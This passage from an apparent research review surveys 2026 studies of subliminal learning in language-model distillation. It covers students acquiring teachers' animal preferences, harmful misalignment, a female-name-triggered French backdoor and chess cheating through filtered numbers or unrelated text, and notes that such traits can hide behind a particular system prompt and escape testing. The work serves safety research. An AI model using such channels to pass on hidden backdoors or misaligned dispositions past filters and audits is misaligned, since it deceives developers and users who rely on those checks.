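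In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues measured transfer ratios instead of percentage points. They altered the teacher models with steering vectors of varying strength, which are directions added to a model's internal activations to shift its behavior. They trained the students only on benign data, then tested them with 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench.

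With Llama-2-7B-Chat, transfer appeared abruptly above a certain steering strength, with ratios of 0.25 and 0.32, close to the 0.24 that Dubiński and colleagues found for letter counting. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, transfer rose continuously with steering strength and reached a ratio of 0.61. A student can therefore acquire more than half of a shift in its teacher's behavior without training on any harmful example. Benign data is a less strict test than bare numbers, though, because even an answer to a harmless question can show a change in tone or caution.

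The trait can also survive more than one round of training. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* follows chains of models in which each student becomes the next teacher. In chains where the trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly in later ones.

The student seems to acquire the general kind of trait its teacher had more reliably than the exact trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* covers 30 traits in each category, including cities, animals and colors, and several kinds of training data, from two-digit numbers to chemical symbols and Python code. In 678 of 900 evaluations, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, measured by the rise in log-probability. In 508 of those, a trait from the same group as the teacher's, such as another color of similar hue, gained more. The teacher's own trait still came first in about a quarter of the evaluations, compared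 with the one in 30 expected by chance.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found a more specific effect in Pythia-160M. The teacher's animal gained 5 to 61 percentage points of probability, depending on the animal and the version of the model, while none of the nine other animals gained more than 1.7. The two papers may differ because one fine-tuned its teachers and the other prompted them. Another possible reason is that ten assorted animals include fewer close relatives than 30 do.

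It is also unclear whether the student acquires a preference at all. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that the teachers in this research love their animal, so a student that answers "owl" may like owls or may just be primed to mention them. Blank and colleagues report that a student of the cat teacher never names cats as its least favorite animal. This is evidence for a real preference, at least for cats in that model.

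### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect depends on one training method, LoRA, which would make it matter much less. In the paper's roughly 10,000 experiments, mostly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, transfer rose and then fell as the LoRA rank increased. The preference for cats peaked at rank 8, where students named cats in 39% of answers, compared with 9.5% for the original model. The preference for owls peaked at rank 64, at 21%, compared with 1.3% for the original model. The effect was weak or absent at much lower or higher ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning.

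But Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at every rank. A July 2026 reply to their paper reported results for the same model with the learning rate tuned separately for each rank, excluding students that had become incoherent. With 10,000 examples, students trained at low ranks now acquired the trait well, but those trained at rank 256 or with full fine-tuning still did not, at any learning rate. With 250,000 examples, the trait passed at every LoRA rank, and full fine-tuning approached the same level as the number of examples rose to a million.

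Repeating examples was a poor substitute for adding new ones. At high ranks, 40 passes through 10,000 examples produced less transfer than 2 passes through 25,800. This makes sense if the student is pooling weak evidence about the teacher's distribution, because only new samples add evidence. It is unclear why transfer at higher ranks requires so much more of it. In a different setting, where students learned from selected preference pairs, transfer instead grew with rank.

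The inverted U is therefore specific to one learning rate and one dataset size, and "artifact" is too strong for subliminal learning in general. But full fine-tuning does seem to block the effect with 10,000 examples and the usual AdamW optimizer. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* supports this, reporting no transfer in Pythia-160M at any of eight learning rates. Real distillation can involve far more data, such as the millions of exchanges that Anthropic reported, although Claude presumably did not share a base model with those students.

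Researchers may also fail to find transfer because training was too short. One of Blank and colleagues' student models showed no preference for peacocks after two epochs but a clear one after ten. The debate about LoRA cannot settle what happened in the original owl experiment, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains models.

### A trait that depends on the prompt

Nief and colleagues also found that a student may show the trait only when the system prompt is the one it trained with. The reply did not address this finding. The table gives the percentage of answers that named wolves, for students at rank 32. The original model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers.

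| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's default prompt | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

The default prompt identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud, and the ChatGPT prompt identifies it as ChatGPT, created by OpenAI. The student with the strongest preference, at 95.7%, almost never chose wolves when the prompt identified it as Qwen.

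With an empty prompt, the students trained with the Qwen and ChatGPT prompts name wolves at almost the same rate, even though one has a much stronger preference for wolves than the other. So about 13% is probably how often Qwen names wolves without a system prompt. In that case, the 12.9% is no sign of the trait, even in a weakened form.

This makes inherited traits harder to detect in a student. A developer could test the student with one system prompt, find nothing, and release it to customers who use a different prompt.

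The test prompt does not have to match the training prompt exactly. In the owl experiments at rank 128, students trained with the default system prompt named owls in 13.5% of answers when that prompt was in its usual place. When Nief and colleagues moved the same words to the start of the user's message, the rate was 57.9%. The strength of the effect is also hard to predict from one animal to another. The ChatGPT prompt that worked well for wolves produced no preference for cats at any rank. Two datasets from the same teacher can also give quite different results, and the choice of dataset mattered more than the random seed used in training.

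The effect does not always depend on the prompt. When Nief and colleagues removed the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, the effect disappeared. But the Pythia students in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* showed strong preferences without a system prompt or chat template. They trained on plain lists of numbers and were tested on completing sentences such as "My favorite animal is the". Dependence on the prompt may be specific to chat models, whose training examples all start with the same few words.

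### The optimizer dispute

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same learning rate for every weight, while Adam and other adaptive optimizers scale each weight's step separately.

Blank and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning in language models requires an adaptive optimizer. When they trained Qwen with plain SGD, it did not pick up the teacher's preference for cats, even after they adjusted the learning rate so that SGD reached about the same training loss as Adam. They suggest that a small share of the LoRA weights have very large gradients, which dominate the update under SGD and mask the weak but consistent signal of the trait, while Adam scales these gradients down.

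They tested this by running Adam for one epoch, recording its scale for each weight, and using those fixed scales in a new run with SGD. The trait then passed. It also passed when they froze the 10% of weights with the smallest scales (those with the largest gradients) and gave all the others the same scale. This supports their explanation but undercuts the claim that adaptive optimizers are necessary, because the last run used no adaptive scaling.

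Nief and colleagues reported that plain SGD transfers traits about as well as AdamW in the same Qwen model. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this with Nief's settings.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports a more careful search in Pythia-160M, with a range of learning rates for each optimizer, preferences for dogs and lions, and a control student for every run. With LoRA, SGD transferred the preferences at least as strongly as AdamW, but its best learning rate was several hundred times as large, so a search limited to ordinary learning rates would have found no transfer with SGD. Full fine-tuning with SGD also transferred the preferences, though less strongly, on the same 10,000 examples from which AdamW had transferred nothing.

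Training for 20 epochs on nothing but numbers made these students worse at predicting ordinary text. In the runs with strong transfer, their loss on such text rose by roughly 1 to 4 nats per token. Even a 1-nat rise means that the model typically gives the correct next token only about 37% of the probability it gave before, and few developers would release a student this damaged. The damage does not explain the preference, though, since full fine-tuning with AdamW did as much harm without passing the preference on.

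In a much simpler system, Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits and gave it three extra outputs that had no role in the task. A student trained only to match those three outputs classified more than half of the test digits correctly. The effect here did not depend on the optimizer, and even one step of SGD produced it. However, the student was trained on the teacher's exact output values rather than on samples.

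Later experiments by Blank and colleagues also make their failures with full fine-tuning look less final. They had found no transfer from system-prompted teachers in Qwen, Llama or OLMo. But when they used steering vectors to make teachers talk like pirates or like Shakespeare, fully fine-tuned students did pick up these styles from number lists, although less often than LoRA students did. These experiments used 100,000 lists per teacher instead of 10,000, so the amount of data may again partly explain the difference.

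An adaptive optimizer is therefore not necessary in general, though two teams disagree about whether plain SGD transfers traits in Qwen. The answer matters little to most developers, because they already use Adam or AdamW, and every team found that these optimizers transfer traits with LoRA.

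## Experiments that compare sampled text with probabilities

Most experiments on subliminal learning train every student in the same way, so they cannot show how much a teacher's probabilities add to its text. A few papers from 2026 train students in more than one way, but some of them also change the teacher or the amount of data. The probabilities add a little to the transfer in some cases and account for nearly all of it in others.

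### Students of a misaligned teacher

Askin and colleagues came closest to a clean comparison. They made a teacher by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on about 4,100 harmful answers of a single kind, such as bad medical advice. The student was the same model before fine-tuning. Its training prompts were 240 everyday requests on 29 subjects, from cooking to religion, and the teacher answered each one five times. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers, and the researchers discarded any that scored below 60 out of 100 for alignment or coherence.

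One student trained on the text of the remaining answers, and another trained on the teacher's full probability distributions for those answers. A third trained on-policy, writing its own answers to the same requests. All three trained for three epochs with the same batch size, learning rate and LoRA rank.

The researchers did this with four teachers, then tested every model on requests for advice and critique in medicine and sports. The original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%. The researchers also repeated the training with math problems instead of the everyday requests.

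| What the student trained on | Misaligned answers after everyday requests | Transfer ratio | Misaligned answers after math problems | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | 57.6% | 66% | 25.6% | 25% |
| Its own text, with the teacher's probability for each token | 67.2% | 79% | 24.5% | 23% |
| The teacher's text, with full distributions | 71.5% | 85% | 31.8% | 33% |

The paper does not report transfer ratios. The ratios in the table are calculated from its misalignment rates. In log-odds, the ratios for everyday requests would be 69%, 79% and 84%, so the choice of scale makes little difference for those requests.

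Text alone therefore passed on about two thirds of the disposition. This took at most 1,200 answers of up to 256 tokens each (roughly 300,000 tokens in total), far fewer than the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported. The choice of requests probably helped, since another model rated a third of them as leaving obvious room for a harmful reply. In one, for example, a person who has had enough of their husband asks what to do.

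The benefit of full distributions also depended on the teacher. It was 9 to 12 points for the two teachers that had learned to give harmful advice, and 16 to 18 points for the two that had learned to write harmful critiques.

Slow training does not seem to explain why the text-only students picked up less of their teachers' misalignment. In a larger set of runs, with twelve teachers and tests in all twelve combinations of task and field, Askin and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method. The teachers averaged 52.1% misaligned answers, students of sampled text 29.8%, students of full distributions 39.9% and on-policy students 41.2%. The text-only students had nearly stopped improving after the second epoch. Results were similar for two other models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. Sampled text transferred the least misalignment every time, while on-policy training and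 full distributions were so close that their order for Llama differs between two tables in the paper.

Sampling noise is a more likely cause. The second and third epochs added no new samples from the teacher, so a larger corpus might have narrowed the gap. The filter may also have contributed, because it removed the teacher's worst answers from the text, while the other student still received the full distributions at every remaining position. The experiment cannot separate these two causes.

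Removing misaligned answers from the student's own output before each update did not reduce the on-policy transfer. The filter kept 80% to 85% of the samples, and the Llama students ended at 39.6%, compared with 39.3% without it. So on-policy training did not work merely by rewarding the student's occasional harmful answers.

### Whose text and whose probabilities

Askin and colleagues tested whether the text or the probabilities matter more by having one model write the text and another supply the probabilities as soft labels.

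One test with Qwen3-14B used two teachers, one that had learned to give harmful explanations of medical topics and one that had learned to leave the warnings out of summaries of sports texts. Both teachers answered the same everyday requests. The table shows how often their students then gave misaligned answers to three kinds of request.

| Source of the probabilities | Author of the text | Medical explanations | Medical advice | Sports summaries |
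|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical model | Medical model | 65.2% | 74.8% | 25.8% |
| Medical model | Sports model | 61.5% | 76.0% | 26.5% |
| Sports model | Medical model | 5.0% | 20.8% | 19.5% |
| Sports model | Sports model | 8.5% | 22.2% | 24.5% |

Changing the author of the text moved these figures by at most 5 points, while changing the source of the probabilities moved those in the two medical columns by more than 50 points.

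Students learned a teacher's good behavior from its probabilities even when the text was openly harmful. The researchers took Llama students that gave misaligned answers 75.3% of the time and trained them on 800 of the harmful examples that had caused the misalignment, using the probabilities of the original, well-behaved model as the target. The rate of misaligned answers fell to 3.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples would have reinforced the harmful behavior, because the target would have been the text itself.

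The choice of prompts affected how much transferred. The math runs transferred far less than the runs with everyday requests, even though they used more than six times as many answers and about twice as many training steps. Askin and colleagues suggest this is because a math solution has fewer positions where a misaligned teacher would predict a different token from an ordinary one. The 31.8% figure for full distributions on math comes from a run with 7,500 problems; elsewhere the paper reports 28.0%, from a run with 2,000.

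In that smaller run, they also replaced the teacher's solutions with the correct solutions from the dataset. The student still reached 21.8%, although no misaligned model had written any of its training text. The experiment has no control student, but a control is hardly necessary when the student trains on full distributions, as it is in the text-only math runs. If the original model had been the teacher, the student would have started as an exact copy of it, so the KL divergence would have been zero and the student would have had nothing to learn. The rise from 6.7% must therefore come from the misaligned teacher's probabilities.

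Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines the direction of transfer (the tasks and fields in which the student goes wrong), while the data determines the amount. Their evidence about direction is strong, but their claim about the amount is slightly oversimplified, because the teacher affects that too. Across the three kinds of request in the table and a fourth, on finance, the medical model's student averaged 52.8% misaligned answers and the sports model's student 16.4%, when each was trained on text from its own teacher.

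### Learning a random network

Dubiński and colleagues found a case where the result depended on whether the student learned from sampled text or from probabilities. The task was to predict the output of a small neural network that has 420 parameters and turns four whole numbers between −50 and 50 into four others. Because the network's weights are random, no language model could have learned the task in pretraining.

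The teacher, a version of the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, learned the task from 50,000 examples. It reached an R-squared of 0.92, meaning its predictions accounted for 92% of the variation in the correct answers. Always guessing the average scores 0, and the best linear formula scores 0.27.

The teacher then extended 250,000 short lists of words and answered 10,000 general instructions. The researchers removed every text that contained a digit or a word from the task prompt. They also removed digits, number words and task words from the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position, then rescaled the remaining probabilities. One student trained on these probabilities, and another trained on the sampled tokens with the same settings.

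The first student reached an R-squared of 0.38 and the second 0.00. The second student's average error was slightly larger than if it had always guessed the average. Both students still learned the answer format, giving four whole numbers in every test, while the original model did so in only 3 of 3,000.

The format is a single habit that one small change in the weights could produce in every answer. The network's behavior takes hundreds of numbers to describe, and each probably has only a faint effect on how the teacher continues a list of words. Sampled text could therefore contain enough evidence to learn the format but far too little to learn the network's behavior.

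However, the comparison may exaggerate the difference. Both students used the same learning rate and made 20 passes through the same data, which probably put the hard-label student at a disadvantage. The 0.38 is also the best of three results. For two other random networks, students trained on the probabilities reached 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below what a linear formula achieves.

The results for letter counting were very different. Students trained on sampled text alone improved from 27.3% to 44.1%, and the score rose to 59.8% when Dubiński and colleagues restricted LoRA to the attention layers, the parts of the network that move information between positions. The teacher scored 95.2%, so the transfer ratio was 0.48. For counts from 11 to 15, which were beyond the range of the teacher's training, the student was right 11.1% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the original model.

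No student in this experiment was trained on the teacher's probabilities, so the experiment does not show what they would have added. But training on 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions was enough to pass on almost half of the teacher's gain. The original model could already count letters, though badly, and strengthening an ability probably takes less information than creating one. Most of the dispositions in this research are also things the student can already do.

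### A French backdoor and a game of chess

Dubiński and colleagues also tested a backdoor with both channels. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French when a prompt mentions a female name and in English otherwise. The students saw only lists of numbers.

Three students learned from their teachers' probabilities, restricted to the 29 tokens that can occur in such lists, so the training did not include probabilities for French words. On prompts with female names, the students answered in French 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8% of the time, an average of 23.5%, compared with 95.5% for their teachers. They never did so for male names or for prompts without a name, so they had learned the condition as well as the behavior.

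A fourth student learned the backdoor from sampled numbers. It trained on 4.5 million lists, compared with about 90,000 for each of the others, and first answered in French after about 3.4 million. It answered in French on 17.0% of the prompts with female names at one checkpoint, and on 8.5% at the end of training.

The students differed in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't show that probabilities are worth 50 times as much text. The fourth student had a different teacher, whose backdoor came from a steering vector instead of fine-tuning. The fourth student also used LoRA of rank 1 on all layers, while the others used rank 8 on the attention layers only. For those three, the researchers kept only the half of the lists that were most typical of the teacher. The three students went through their lists 16 times, so each processed about 1.4 million examples in total.

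The choice of LoRA layers alone could determine whether the behavior transferred. When both teacher and student used rank 8 on all layers, the student answered in French at most 1.0% of the time. The fourth student's results do show that sampled numbers can transmit a conditional behavior, given enough of them.

The chess experiment used only probabilities. The teacher was Qwen3.6-27B with a steering vector that made it try to cheat in nearly every game. Its three students trained on 100,000 lists of numbers, again with probabilities for the 29 permitted tokens. They tried to cheat in 62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0% of games, an average of 58.3%, and won 43.2% of games, so many of the attempts succeeded.

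The transfer ratio is about 0.53 if we take the teacher's rate as 100% and the original model's 10.9% as the baseline. Each student played only 64 games, so its rate has a standard error of about 6 points, but the control students cheated so rarely that chance cannot explain the difference. This is among the strongest results so far showing a harmful disposition passing through numbers. The experiment did not test whether sampled numbers would have been enough, because no student trained on them.

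### Animal preferences

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* tests hard labels (sampled text) and soft labels (the teacher's probabilities) in two separate experiments, mostly with Pythia-160M. In the hard-label experiment, the researchers fine-tuned teachers on 50 short statements of preference and trained students on 10,000 lists of numbers. In the soft-label experiment, the teachers usually learned their preference from about 8,000 documents in the style of web pages, encyclopedia articles and forum posts, which mention in passing, for example, how popular bears are. The student then continued passages of ordinary text for up to 128 tokens, and the teacher computed its full probability distribution at every position.

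The soft-label students needed fewer training steps than the hard-label students. After about 5,000 continuations, every soft-label student gave its teacher's animal a higher probability than its control student did, with median gains of 9 to 31 percentage points depending on the animal. The gains peaked at 16 to 43 points after 20,000 to 60,000 continuations. Hard-label transfer typically peaked after 3 to 10 passes through the 10,000 lists.

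However, the soft-label students' 5,000 continuations contain up to 640,000 tokens, each with a full distribution, whereas many of the hard-label teachers stopped after a single number. The comparison therefore supports the claim that students learn faster from soft labels per training step, but not necessarily per token.

Soft labels also transferred the preference more consistently. This advantage was small when teacher and student shared a base model, because 97% of the hard-label students also ended with a stronger preference than any of their controls. It was much larger when teacher and student had different pretraining.

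The final strength of the preference is hard to compare because the teachers were so different. The soft-label teacher built from Pythia-160M gave "bear" an average probability of only 28% when completing sentences about its favorite animal, while the hard-label training could make a teacher name its animal almost every time. One teacher of the hard-label kind, with a preference for lions, also passed its preference on in soft-label training, so the success of soft labels does not depend on the documents.

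The transfer also doesn't depend on who writes the text. The researchers trained students on their own text and on real text, using forward and reverse KL, and in all four combinations every student preferred bears more than its control did. In the experiment by Piskorz and colleagues, reverse KL mostly failed to make students reason in Spanish, so a method that transmits one habit can fail to transmit another.

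The strength of a teacher's preference did not reliably predict how much of it the students acquired. A teacher trained on documents that mentioned bears near the start was about as biased as one trained on documents that mentioned them near the end, but its students acquired much less of the preference. First-person documents produced a more biased teacher than third-person documents did, but weaker transfer. The effect of position may come from how the test was set up. The teacher scored the student's text only from the 65th token onward, and in a short document an early mention of bears would usually come before that. The teacher trained on early mentions may therefore have learned to expect bears mainly where the student got no feedback.

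Keeping only the teacher's top 5 to 30 tokens transferred more of the preference than using the full vocabulary did. This may be because the top-K loss rescales the kept probabilities to sum to 100%, which exaggerates the preference wherever "bear" is among the kept tokens. For example, if the top ten tokens hold 70% of the teacher's probability and "bear" has 7%, the student's target for "bear" is 10%.

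The fewer tokens the researchers kept, the worse the students became at predicting ordinary text. Keeping only the top token damaged the Pythia-160M students so severely that the researchers excluded them from the results.

Much of the soft-label effect in the Pythia students came from the probabilities of animal names, since transfer fell sharply without them. These students were largely learning directly that "bear" was a likely next word. The advantage was different in the experiments with random networks and number lists, where Dubiński and colleagues had removed the telltale tokens from the probabilities too. Their students gained from probabilities that showed no more obvious sign of the teacher's disposition than the text did.

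### Preference labels

In the narrowest channel, tested by Magistrali and colleagues, a biased judge only decides which of the student's own number sequences is better, so the student receives neither the teacher's text nor its probabilities. For cats, the effect was close to that of training on numbers from a cat-loving teacher. For lions it was far larger, with a gain of 9.5 on the researchers' scale, compared with 1.4 from the teacher's numbers. For pandas it was smaller, at 0.3 compared with 4.6.

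A few bits of judgment can have more effect than whole sequences of numbers because picking only the extremes concentrates the signal, and the students had 30,000 pairs to learn from. The comparison also favors the labels because the teacher's numbers had an unusually weak effect for lions.

A second round of training did not reliably strengthen the preference. The researchers had the trained students write new sequences for the judge and then trained them again. With ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred sequences, the difference between students trained on normal and reversed labels grew for all three animals, for example from 2.3 to 3.7 for lions. The difference shrank for all three with direct preference optimization, which had worked much better in the first round.

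These labels depended on the judge's exact probabilities. In practice, judges usually read two answers and name the better one, so Magistrali and colleagues also showed a judge two sequences and asked which better reflected its inner preferences.

With a judge that got its bias from a system prompt, the students trained on reversed labels usually ended up with the stronger preference, the opposite of what the labels should produce. For cats, this happened on every test question. With a judge that had acquired its bias through training and also had the prompt, the students trained on normal labels had the stronger preference on 84% of questions for lions and 62% for pandas, but only 2% for cats. Because the direction of the effect differs between animals, these results are not good evidence of transmission. The channel clearly works when someone selects the pairs using the judge's probabilities,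 but the evidence that it works when the judge only states its choice is still weak.

### When the probabilities matter

For a broad disposition that the student can already show, the channel seems to matter only moderately. In the Llama experiment, full distributions added 14 points to what text alone transmitted. Replacing the everyday requests with math problems reduced transfer by 32 points for the text-only students and 40 for the full-distribution students. In letter counting, limiting LoRA to the attention layers added 16 points without changing the channel. A developer might therefore limit such transfer more by choosing the prompts carefully than by withholding the probabilities.

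Whether the student learns from sampled text or from probabilities matters much more when the teacher has something detailed to pass on, such as the random network, or when there is little text. More text should help in these cases, and results from the student trained on 4.5 million lists of numbers suggest that it does, even for a conditional behavior.

More text cannot restore what a filter has removed, and it does not help if the teacher did not write it. The misaligned teacher did not write the correct math solutions, so ordinary fine-tuning on them could not have passed on its disposition. Training on the teacher's probabilities for the same solutions did pass it on.

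None of these papers measures how much sampled text a student needs to match one trained on the teacher's probabilities. That would require using a single teacher, tuning the learning rate for each channel, and adding fresh text until the text-only student stopped improving. The 66% and 85% in the Llama experiment come from one corpus of 240 prompts, and the gap between them could be narrower with a commercial corpus thousands of times as large.

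## How a student recovers a trait from text that does not mention it

A misaligned teacher's attitude can show in its answers to everyday questions, but not in a list of numbers. Training on such lists can still change a student's favorite animal, mainly because the student starts as a copy of the teacher's base model. The same weights produce the numbers and the answers about animals, so a weight change that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's tends to make its other answers more like the teacher's too. Cloud and colleagues proved a simple version of this claim. Other researchers have since studied which tokens carry the signal and what changes inside the student.

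### One step toward the teacher

Let $\theta$ be the weights of the base model. Fine-tuning has changed the teacher's weights to $\theta + d$, while the student still has the weights $\theta$. For any input, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. If $d$ is small enough, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $Jd$.

The student now takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With learning rate $\eta$, its weights change by

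$$\Delta = \eta\, J^\top J d$$

The inner product of this change with $d$ shows whether the student has moved toward the teacher:

$$d^\top \Delta = \eta\, d^\top J^\top J d = \eta\, \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length is never negative, so the step has a component in the teacher's direction unless $Jd$ is zero. In that case, the two models already agree on this input and the student does not move. The argument does not depend on the input's content, so it applies to numbers, computer code and random noise.

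Student language models usually minimize cross-entropy or KL divergence instead of squared error. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) gives the corresponding step as $J^\top H J d$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits and $H = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ depends only on the student's next-token probabilities $p$. The inner product of this step with $d$ is the variance of the logit changes $Jd$ under those probabilities, so it is also never negative. Tokens sampled as unfiltered, untruncated text produce the same step on average, but with far more noise.

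A student can move toward the teacher overall without moving closer on every trait. Suppose a model has two weights and outputs their inner product with a two-number input. Let $d = (1, 0.5)$, and let the trait be the output on the input (1, 0), which is 1 higher for the teacher than for the student. The table shows the effect of training the student for one step on some other input, at a learning rate of 1.

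| Training input | Gap between teacher and student | Change in the student's weights | Inner product with $d$ | Change in the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | (0.60, 0.80) | 1.0 | +0.60 |
| (−0.3, 0.95) | 0.175 | (−0.053, 0.166) | 0.031 | −0.053 |

Training on either input moves the student toward the teacher, but training on (−0.3, 0.95) slightly lowers the trait. More steps on that input alone would not raise it, because they would only close the small gap that remains between student and teacher on that input. Alternating between the two inputs would eventually recover all of $d$, since two independent equations determine two weights. Varied data therefore makes any particular trait more likely to pass to the student.

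The trait could not have fallen if it had been the only thing the teacher learned. With $d = (1, 0)$, a step on any input either raises the output on (1, 0) or leaves it unchanged. The theorem's guarantee applies to the teacher's whole change, and a real teacher usually learns much besides the trait.

### After the first step

The proof covers one small step from weights that teacher and student share. After that step the student has new weights and a new $J$, and the next step could undo some of the progress on the trait. If $d$ is large, $Jd$ is a poor approximation of the difference in outputs. If the student starts from a different base model, the difference between the two sets of weights is not small.

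In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) work out how far the guarantee extends in Cloud and colleagues' digit classifier. The student there learns only to match a few extra outputs on images of random noise. If the teacher has taken a single training step on one image, the student's class scores for that image change by a matrix of the form $MM^\top$ times the direction in which the teacher's training pushed those scores. Multiplying by such a matrix can shrink or bend a direction but never reverse it. After many teacher steps, the matrix's two factors come from different weights and different images, so it no longer has this symmetric form. Li and colleagues argue that a component of that form remains and keeps pushing the student in the right direction.

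Their formula also explains two other findings. More extra outputs transmit more of the skill, because the rank of the matrix cannot exceed the number of extra outputs. Noise transmits the skill better than real images because it pushes the network's weights in more varied directions, much as alternating the inputs does in the two-weight example.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, trained 100 digit classifiers in this way. At each training step, they compared the gradient of the student's actual task with the gradient that would have improved its digit recognition. The two agreed in direction on 78% of steps, but only slightly. Their average cosine was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The network has about 270,000 weights, and two random directions in that many dimensions would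 typically have a cosine of about 0.002, positive or negative.

This slight tilt was enough for the students to learn to recognize 55.3% of the test digits on average, with a range from 26% to 76%. Kitkana and Arora then removed the part of the gradient that helped with digits from every step where the tilt was positive. Accuracy fell to 10.1%, chance level, but the students matched the extra outputs as well as before. The intervention is somewhat one-sided, because it left in place the steps with a negative tilt, which hurt digit recognition. Still, it shows that a student can learn the task it trains on without acquiring the trait.

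In the same kind of network, the direction of the first step predicts much of the result. Madl calls the cosine between that step and $d$ the coverage. In the two-weight example, coverage is 0.89 for the input (0.6, 0.8) and 0.16 for (−0.3, 0.95). Across digit classifiers, the rank correlation between coverage and how much the student learned was about 0.95. The theorem gives only the sign of the movement, but coverage gives some idea of its size, and a developer could calculate it before training the student.

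### From a prompt to a steering vector

The theorem does not apply directly to the owl experiment. The teacher there has the same weights as the student and differs only in its system prompt, so $d$ is zero.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* proves that a teacher's prompt can be identified from its text, even when the text does not mention the trait. When the base model is given a candidate prompt, its average loss on the teacher's text equals a constant plus the KL divergence between the distributions under the true prompt and the candidate. The loss is therefore lowest for the true prompt. For number lists from teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, the loss was 0.410 nats per token with the true prompt and 0.523 with no prompt. A search guided by this loss found a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts.

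The search also worked on lists from which students had learned nothing, so the information was in the text and ordinary fine-tuning had failed to use it. Models that had shown no subliminal learning began to show it when the researchers added a few meaningless tokens to the system prompt, or trained only the table that turns tokens into vectors. The researchers chose these changes because they expected them to make it easier for training to imitate a prompt.

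Blank and colleagues argue that the student usually learns a steering vector in place of the prompt. To find the teacher's vector, they ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same requests for numbers with a cat-loving prompt and with a neutral one, and averaged the difference in its activations. The student's vector was the average difference between its activations before and after fine-tuning. During training, the student's vector became closely aligned with the teacher's, while the vectors of students trained by a neutral teacher stayed at a cosine similarity of about 0.1 to it.

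To test whether the vectors cause the effect, Blank and colleagues intervened on both models. When they kept the cat-loving prompt but removed the teacher's vector from its activations, students trained on the resulting text acquired almost none of the preference. When they dropped the prompt and added the vector, students did acquire it. Adding the student's vector to the student model before any fine-tuning also produced a preference for cats. Resetting the trained student's activations along that direction removed more than half of the preference.

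A student could acquire a preference from numbers by learning the vector that produces it in the teacher. Adding a vector to a model's activations has effects related to the vector's meaning, such as more talk about cats, and side effects peculiar to that model, such as making certain numbers slightly more likely. Filtering the teacher's text removes the talk about cats but leaves the side effects. A student can reproduce these side effects by learning the vector, and it then acquires the vector's other effects too. Students also learned vectors that researchers had chosen at random, but showed no recognizable trait because those vectors had no recognizable meaning.

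Steering also fits the theorem better than prompting does, because adding a fixed vector at one layer is equivalent to adding a bias term there, which is a change in the weights. A prompted teacher that behaves like a steered one is therefore close to having a small $d$, although the student may have to approximate the bias term with other weights.

If this account is right, traits should pass only if the teacher's vector can produce them. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals and found a rank correlation of 0.75 in Qwen between how well steering the original model with the vector produced the preference and how much of the preference the student acquired. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither steering nor training produced a preference.

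*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* gives a reason to be careful with such correlations. Among its 102 fine-tuned teachers that preferred dogs, the correlation between steering and transfer was 0.80, but it disappeared once the researchers controlled for how strongly each teacher preferred dogs. A teacher with a stronger preference may produce both a more effective steering vector and a student that acquires more of the preference. Because all these teachers preferred the same animal, the result does not show that differences between animals have the same cause.

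Two other papers report findings that conflict with those of Blank and colleagues on prompted teachers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) finds that students of steered teachers imitate the steering vector, while students of prompted teachers do not. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that training on a steered teacher's text shifts the student's activations along the vector, at the layers where the researchers had applied it, but its method for recovering the vector failed in preliminary experiments with prompted teachers. A prompt may affect each layer and position differently, in which case averaging over many prompts, as Blank and colleagues did, could show a common direction that other methods miss. The interventions by Blank and colleagues are stronger evidence than a comparison of activations, but they covered few models, and the effect was much weaker in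 Gemma than in Qwen.

The side effects of a vector may have no simple description. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made transfer 2.7 times as strong in Gemma and 1.8 times as strong in Llama. This suggests that accidental structure in the weights helps to carry the signal. The paper notes that it tried only one version of the test and that the relationship may not be causal.

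### Which tokens carry the signal

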